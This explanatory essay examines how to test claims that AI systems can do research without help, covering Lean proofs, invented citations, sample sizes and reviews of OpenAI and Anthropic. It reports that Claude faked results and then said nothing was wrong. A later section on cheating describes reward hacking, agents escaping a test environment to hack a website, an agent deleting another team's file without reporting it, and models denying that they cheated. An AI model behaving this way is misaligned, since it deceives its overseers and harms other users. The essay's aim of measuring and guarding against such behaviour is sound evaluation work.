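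Lean also reduces how accurate a model must be to complete a long task. The independent kernel checked 1,484,729 definitions and results. If a model had to write that many in a row without any help, the simple formula p^n implies that it would need an error rate of about one in two million to succeed half the time. With Lean, the model can try again when a step is rejected as invalid. Failed attempts take time and money, but they can't end up in the finished proof.

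On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI and without such protection. It claimed to prove the generalised form of the hypothesis that Alpöge's code also covers. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models.

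A successful check in Lean confirms only the formal proof. Torres cites work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on another AI result, OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. They show that its Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one, so checking the Lean proof doesn't confirm the written proof. Alpöge's proof avoids this problem because it has no written version to match, but mathematicians trust the result without yet understanding it. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to Alpöge's proof with three AI systems, though the guide still assumes thirteen intermediate claims without proving them.

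### Invented references and mistaken corrections

Deloitte Australia's 2025 report for the country's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations reviewed a computer system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. It cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, became suspicious because the report credited a colleague with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside the colleague's field. Deloitte issued a corrected version, which disclosed the use of a language model, and agreed to refund part of its fee.

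Audits find that invented references are a small share of citations, but even a few can discredit a report. Anyone at Deloitte could have caught the ones in its report by looking them up, without understanding the computer system or repeating the analysis.

In November 2026, a project on Casey Handmer's website used Claude Opus 5.5 to look for mistakes in published astrophysics papers and reported 872 major errors. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) found that many of the supposed errors were Claude's own mistakes.

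The announcement said the project had audited 50,000 papers, but nearly all of them got only a shallow screening for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, which found very little. The 872 major errors came from a closer look at 659 papers, including the 200 most cited. An average of 1.3 per paper is high enough to raise doubts about the auditor.

Durrett, a computer scientist, had help from Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist who knew some of the papers. The first supposed error was in a 2015 paper's claim that its simulations of galaxies matched observations. Torrey thought that the paper's wording was perhaps generous but that the evidence supported the claim. Claude's correction was hard to read and relied too heavily on one calibration method, which specialists generally avoid using alone. Torrey had co-written one of the papers that criticised the claim, so he had no obvious reason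 to defend it.

Torrey examined too few entries to show what share of the 872 were wrong, but his review does show why a checker can detect 99% of errors and still not be useful. A checker that objected to every sentence would detect all the real errors, but specialists would have to sort them from the false alarms. Durrett writes that the project ended up "spending human time fixing AI's errors".

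### Checking, expertise and intervention

In both failures, outsiders discovered the problem after publication. Wallsten had a second model repeat his calculations before releasing the report, and Alpöge released his proof in a form that anyone with enough computing power could check. The kind of check matters as much as the timing. Looking up the references would have exposed Deloitte's invented citations, but not a misleading comparison in Wallsten's study.

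Expertise helped people notice faults that the models missed. In *Vibe physics*, Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, describes writing a theoretical physics paper with Claude in two weeks instead of the usual year. He considers his knowledge of the field essential for judging the model's accuracy. He found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make plots match instead of looking for the real errors. When he asked it to double-check its work, it reported no further problems, but he later found more that it had faked. A user who couldn't judge the physics might well have accepted that answer. But expertise helps only if someone uses it, and a firm of Deloitte's size presumably had people who could recognise a false reference.

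People also stepped in often in the successful projects. Schwartz went through more than 110 drafts, Wallsten reviewed each step, and Alpöge worked with Claude for months. Grossmann reports in *Can AI 'vibe research' replace social science?* that Andy Hall, a political scientist at Stanford, had AI extend one of his own papers in an hour and then compared the result with an extension done by hand. None of these projects is evidence that the system could have done the same work alone.

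The economist Jason Furman has come closer to testing that. In *AI Wrote a 90-Page Economics Paper Before Lunch* (Wallsten and Furman, 2026), he describes giving his system, Paperwright, a single sentence about the effects of Britain's minimum wage and getting back a 90-page paper three hours later. The system can choose a question, find data, run the analysis and send the paper to its own automated referees. This shows that a system can now produce a complete economics paper with almost no help. Whether the conclusions are right depends on the same kinds of judgment that Wallsten made himself, and automated referees may miss the same errors as the system that wrote the paper.

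These few cases can't show which factor matters most. The Riemann proof had the best verification, an expert user and months of guidance, so any of the three might explain its success. Difficult projects may also need more intervention, so projects with more intervention could fail more often even if each intervention helped.

### Why cases can't give a success rate

One case is enough to show that something is possible, so we now know that AI systems can contribute to major mathematics, however many of their other attempts failed. A case can also show how a failure happens, as when Claude reassured Schwartz about work it had faked. But case reports don't show how often a system succeeds or fails, because people don't choose at random which projects to write about.

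People are more likely to write publicly about striking successes and embarrassing failures than about ordinary results. Suppose people carry out 1,000 projects with AI, of which 20 are striking successes, 30 are embarrassing failures and 950 are unremarkable. If people write publicly about half of the striking successes and failures but only 2% of the rest, readers will see 10 successes, 15 failures and 19 ordinary projects. Failures would then be 34% of published cases but 3% of all projects, and successes would be 23% of published cases but 2% of all projects.

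The people who publish case reports also have interests, which may affect which projects the public hears about. Schwartz's account appeared on Anthropic's website, and Alpöge works for the company. This doesn't weaken the Lean proof, which anyone can check.

Failures also have to be discovered before anyone can publish them. A search of library catalogues is enough to expose an invented book, but a poor comparison group may go unnoticed for years, and economists may disagree about whether it was a mistake even after someone notices it. Published failures therefore probably overrepresent false references and underrepresent unsound conclusions, and some of the reported successes may contain errors that nobody has found.

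## How to test a claim that an AI system can do research unaided

An organisation that wants to hand research to an AI system can run its own test. Case reports don't give a success rate, and published benchmarks may cover quite different work. Suppose a consultancy's analysts spend about four hours on each memo estimating the size of a market. A vendor offers the consultancy an agent that "does market research like an analyst", and the partners want to know whether the agent can write these memos without help.

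### Stating the claim

Almost any result would be compatible with the vendor's sentence. An exact version could be:

*Given a client's written question and access to the web, and with no human help after that, the agent writes a memo that a senior analyst would send to the client unchanged. It does this for at least 80% of the questions the firm receives, for less than $50 per memo.*

This specifies the tasks, the standard, the success rate, the amount of help and the cost. The partners should write it down before they see any results. Otherwise they could easily decide afterwards that a memo with one wrong figure was "basically fine", or that the questions the agent got wrong weren't typical.

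Claims that an AI system can do research unaided are most often vague about how much help it had. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes a scale from 0 to 5 for how far AI automates a task. At level 3, AI does large parts of the work under close direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Only at level 5 does it work from start to finish with little or no human involvement. A claim that a system works unaided means level 5, but the evidence offered for it often comes from level 4. For example, Anthropic's index of work that Claude "leads" counts work done under human supervision.

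Anson Ho's forecasts about his own job at Epoch AI are a good example to follow, because he stated both the standard and the amount of human help for each task.

### Choosing the tasks

The consultancy should list every market-size question it received over, say, the past six months and pick from the list at random. Questions that a partner picks will probably be cleaner or more interesting than usual. The consultancy also needs to keep the questions private and prefer recent ones, to limit contamination.

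Some jobs are too broad to sample from directly. Epoch's paper therefore divides AI research into more than sixty tasks in six categories: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. The paper is named after O\*NET, the US database of occupations, but O\*NET's own task descriptions are too general for this purpose. For example, one is to "analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software". Epoch split a task further if AI might plausibly automate its parts at very different times.

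The same rule would split a market memo into defining the market, finding figures, calculating the estimate and explaining it. An agent may be excellent at finding figures but poor at defining the market, and a test that supplies the definition would not reveal this. Epoch warns that its ratings are subjective and that future AI systems might do research in ways that don't resemble the human process. A list like this is therefore better for finding gaps in a test than for calculating what percentage of research is automated.

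Before running the test, testers need to check that the tasks and the grading work. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Yuxuan Zhu and colleagues published in 2025, separates two conditions. A task is valid if an agent can complete it only by having the ability being tested, and the grading is valid if a pass means that the agent completed the task. Zhu and colleagues found that τ-bench, the customer-service test, counted empty responses as successes on some tasks. Testers can catch many such faults simply by having a person complete each task with the materials the agent will get, and by grading a blank answer to see whether it passes.

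### A human baseline

The consultancy's analysts should write memos on the same questions, with the same materials, and the graders should mark them alongside the agent's. A 60% pass rate for the agent is poor if the analysts' memos pass 95% of the time. If the analysts' memos pass only 65% of the time, the graders are applying a stricter standard than the firm applies to its own staff.

The analysts compared with the AI system need to be the people who would otherwise do the work, because students or a freelancer new to the subject would set a lower bar. The analysts' working times are also worth recording, because the value of delegating a task depends on how long it would take a person.

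### Running the test

To measure how consistent the agent is, the partners need to run each task several times. Every run should start in a workspace with no notes or files from earlier runs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues' work on reliability suggests useful variations, such as rewording the question or making a tool fail.

Testers should log every human action during a run, including small ones. Restoring a lost internet connection doesn't help the agent with the research, but telling it that a figure looks odd does, and a run with that kind of help isn't an unaided success. Choosing the best of several outputs is also help. If an agent succeeds half the time and makes four independent attempts, at least one will succeed 94% of the time, but a person had to recognise which one.

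The consultancy can also plant traps for which it knows the right response. It might supply one spreadsheet with figures in thousands and another with figures in millions, or ask for a figure that no reliable source contains, in which case the system should report the gap. Half of the runs should use a version of the task without the trap, so that the consultancy can measure the trap's effect by comparing pass rates. The consulting test by Asthana and colleagues could not measure this effect.

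### Grading and reading the logs

Two senior analysts should grade each memo separately without knowing who wrote it. The test organiser can remove names and put every memo in the same template. Graders may still recognise a model's style, so it helps to ask them to guess the author after they give their verdict. If they guess right nearly every time, the grading wasn't blind in practice.

The main question for graders is whether they would send the memo as it stands. Their reasons also matter, because a missing comma and an invented statistic can both lead to a "no". LLM judges can help with narrow criteria, such as whether each figure has a source, but they miss too many errors in whole reports to decide whether a memo passes.

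A good memo can come from bad research. Reading the trajectory shows whether the agent opened the sources it cites and whether it discarded results it didn't like. For example, the InnovationEval logs revealed reruns in which the models had succeeded by luck. Reviewers should read the trajectories of runs that passed as well as those that failed.

For research that takes days, an organisation may be able to afford only a few runs. Kapoor, Arvind Narayanan and colleagues recommend open-world evaluations in such cases, where people closely study the records of long tasks carried out in realistic conditions. Kapoor's shadow evaluation had only two papers, far too few to estimate a success rate, but the original researchers could explain why both were weak.

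### How many tasks

Suppose an agent's true success rate is exactly 95%. The chance that it succeeds on 59 randomly chosen tasks in a row is

0.95^59 ≈ 0.048.

A system with a lower true rate would be even less likely to do this. So 59 successes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is at least 95%. After 58 successes the chance would still be slightly above 5%. The same calculation, extended to allow for failures, gives the number of tasks needed for other targets:

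| Failures in the test | Tasks to show at least 80% success | Tasks to show at least 90% | Tasks to show at least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 29 | 59 |
| 1 | 22 | 46 | 93 |
| 2 | 30 | 61 | 124 |

The evaluator has to choose a cell of the table before the test starts. An evaluator who plans for 59 tasks, sees a failure and extends the test to 93 gives the system a second chance to pass, so the true confidence is below 95%.

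Good systems also often fail small tests. A system with a true success rate of 98% has only a 30% chance of getting through 59 tasks without a failure. With 124 tasks and two failures allowed, its chance of passing is 55%. A failed test therefore leaves open whether the system's true rate is above 95%.

Results at the other extreme are also less conclusive than they look. If a system fails all 11 tasks in a test, as every model did in Epoch's October trial, the highest true rate compatible with that at 95% confidence is

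1 − 0.05^(1/11) ≈ 24%.

This holds only if the tasks are a random sample of the work in question. Epoch's tasks weren't, because it had dropped a chart-making task that a model could usually do. The models it tested might have succeeded on a larger share of all of Epoch's work.

Repeated runs can't replace new tasks. If an agent succeeds on one question 59 times, that shows only that it can answer that question. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation ρ between runs of the same task, and n tasks with m runs each carry about as much information about the average success rate as

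nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

separate tasks. With 20 tasks, eight runs each and a correlation of 0.6, the 160 runs are worth about 31 tasks. Running each task a thousand times would raise that only to about 33. An evaluator with money for 160 runs would learn more about the average from 80 tasks with two runs each, though more runs per task would give a better estimate of how consistent the agent is.

### When delegation pays

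An agent that fails more often than it succeeds can still save time, provided that people check its work. Suppose it completes 46% of four-hour memos, matching OpenAI's unaided rate in October, and an analyst rewrites each failure from scratch. If the check takes an hour, the average time per memo is

1 + 0.54 × 4 = 3.16 hours,

which saves about 50 minutes. If the check takes two hours, the average is 4.16 hours, and the analyst would have done better to write every memo alone. The break-even point is a check of about an hour and 50 minutes.

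This assumes the check catches every failure. If it catches only 80% and never rejects a good memo, nearly a fifth of the memos the firm accepts will be wrong (0.108 out of 0.568). With a one-hour check, delegation stops saving time once each missed failure takes more than about 12 hours to fix. Mistakes that reach a client could easily take longer than that.

The same reasoning gives the success rate an agent would need if nobody checked its work. If we ignore the agent's price, the firm saves four hours on each memo and loses L hours on each failure, so it saves time overall only if the success rate exceeds 1 − 4/L. If each failure loses the firm 40 hours, the agent needs to succeed more than 90% of the time, and at 80 hours it needs more than 95%. A firm can therefore set the target success rate for its test based on how many hours it loses to each failure.

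### Cheating

An agent may pass a test by exploiting a flaw in it, which researchers call reward hacking. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

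The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security startup Gray Swan launched in December, compares how often different models cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that Gray Swan runs each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and reaching the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

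| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

With differences this large, a comparison of two models' raw pass rates could mostly reflect how often each one cheats. Even a low cheating rate matters over many tasks. If an agent had a 0.8% chance of cheating in each run, independent of the other runs, the chance of at least one case in 100 runs would be 55%. The rate in a research test could be higher or lower, depending on what shortcuts the tasks offer.

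The simplest protection is to keep answers, grading code and other people's solutions where the agent can't reach them. Evaluators can also plant a shortcut that leaves a trace when the agent uses it. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) does this with programming tasks, so that software can detect the cheating without a person or an LLM judge. In a research test, the shortcut could be a file labelled as the finished analysis that contains a distinctive wrong figure. Evaluators could then detect copying by searching the agent's report for that figure.

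Asking the agent whether it cheated is much less reliable. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when AISI tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

Agents can also pick up cheating from one another, which is a strong reason to keep repeated runs separate. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that shared a record of their team's submissions. When the instructions made clear that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty, and 94% of those who saw a teammate's accepted cheat did so. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. On a new problem with an empty record, agents cheated 70% of the time if they had earlier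 been able to see an accepted cheat, and 32% if their earlier record had been empty. An evaluator who deletes the cheat but lets the same agents continue may therefore still get contaminated results.

### Weak elicitation

Elicitation means getting a system to perform as well as it can by adjusting its scaffold, instructions, tools and budget. Poor elicitation makes a system look worse than it is. Switching to a different scaffold nearly doubled Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench, before any corrections to the grading.

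The consultancy can guard against this by setting aside about ten practice questions. It can use them to try the vendor's recommended settings and at least one other scaffold, look for runs that stopped because they hit a limit, and raise the budget until the results stop improving. It then freezes the setup and runs the real test once. If it adjusted the setup on the test questions, the score would partly measure how well the setup fits those questions.

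How much elicitation is enough depends on the conclusion. To decide whether to buy the agent, the firm needs to know how it performs with the effort its own staff would put in. Concluding that no current system can write these memos requires far more elicitation, because someone with a better scaffold might prove that conclusion wrong.

Elicitation can also hide human help. In the data-to-paper project, researchers rewrote the dataset descriptions after seeing what the models misunderstood. If every new client question would need similar preparation, that time should count as human work on each memo, whereas time spent writing a general instruction that works for all questions should count only once.

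### OpenAI's research intern

On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that "according to our measurements" it had reached its goal of an automated research intern. It defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

The wording of the goal had varied. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* traces the deadline to October 2025, when chief executive Sam Altman predicted an "intern-level" research assistant by September 2026. In March, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) described the goal as an "autonomous" intern. The definition OpenAI used in September allows a lot of help, because an intern who works autonomously for three days and one who gets directions every hour are both under human direction.

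The table compares it with a testable version. The right-hand column is an invented example, and OpenAI might reasonably prefer a different standard.

| | OpenAI's statement | A testable version |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Well-defined research tasks, some of which take a few days | A random sample of two-to-four-day tasks that OpenAI's teams would give an intern |
| Standard | Not stated | The researcher who set the task would use the result without correcting it |
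| Success rate | Not stated | At least 80% |
| Help | "Under human direction" | A written brief, and nothing afterwards |
| Cost | Not stated for a task | No more than paying an intern for the same work |

OpenAI doesn't specify which measurement settled the matter. Much of its evidence concerns activity. In mid-August, for example, its agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek interprets this as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. A change in people's behaviour is more persuasive. Several teams that held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments noticed falling attendance, and one stopped holding them. That suggests agents solve many technical problems, but a researcher with a broken experiment is usually there to check whether the fix works.

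OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch's six categories. Use grew in all six between January and August, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text. That small share is weak evidence about ability, because a plan takes fewer words than a program and researchers may prefer to do the planning themselves. It is consistent with OpenAI's account that people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

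The success rates fall well short of showing that agents can work unaided for several days. Even in October, agents completed only an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks alone. A task of three working days is about four times as long as a six-hour one. If the risk of failure per hour stayed constant, the success rate on the longer task would be 0.35^4, or 1.5%. If the risk declined during the task as GPT-5's time horizons imply, the rate would be about 7%. Both figures are very rough, and METR's latest horizons suggest much higher rates on tidier tasks, but OpenAI has published nothing that shows a high success rate on tasks this long.

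So the statement is plausible if it means that the system can do some intern-level tasks with a person guiding it. It isn't evidence that the system can do them unaided, and OpenAI didn't claim that in September.

A company of OpenAI's size could afford a direct test. An outside reviewer could draw 30 tasks from the teams' lists, give each to the system and to an intern, and have senior researchers grade the results blind. If each task took an intern about three days, the interns would work about 90 days in total. If the system failed no more than two tasks, OpenAI could state with 95% confidence that the system's success rate on such tasks was at least 80%.

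### METR's review of Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, shows what an outside reviewer can achieve inside an AI company. METR investigated how much AI had sped up Anthropic's research, not whether a system can do research unaided, but a reviewer checking that claim would need similar access.

METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the work, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), this took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly for data analysis. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR could not freely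 use Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

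Access to data on unreleased models made a difference here. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, whereas the internal ones rule that out. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

The estimate also depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggests that this last figure may be lower because the scores of Anthropic's earlier models understated their ability, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It had to rely on judgment because nobody could observe the same company working without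 AI.

METR states that Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." That reason is believable, but the public still has to trust METR's reading of evidence that METR itself describes as often open to several interpretations.

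The terms of the review limited the harm from redactions by letting METR disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether any finding depended heavily on the missing material. METR also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. For a test of unaided research, the developer and the reviewer could go further and agree beforehand to publish the number of tasks, successes and interventions whatever the result, since these numbers would not reveal how a model works.

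An outside reviewer can also accept a company's conclusion but not its evidence. In May, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research, but judged the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report inadequate. The report relied partly on a small staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR based its agreement on other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

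The November work uncovered a more consequential gap, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version's central estimate was just below two, so people who read only the public version could not have known how close it was. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.
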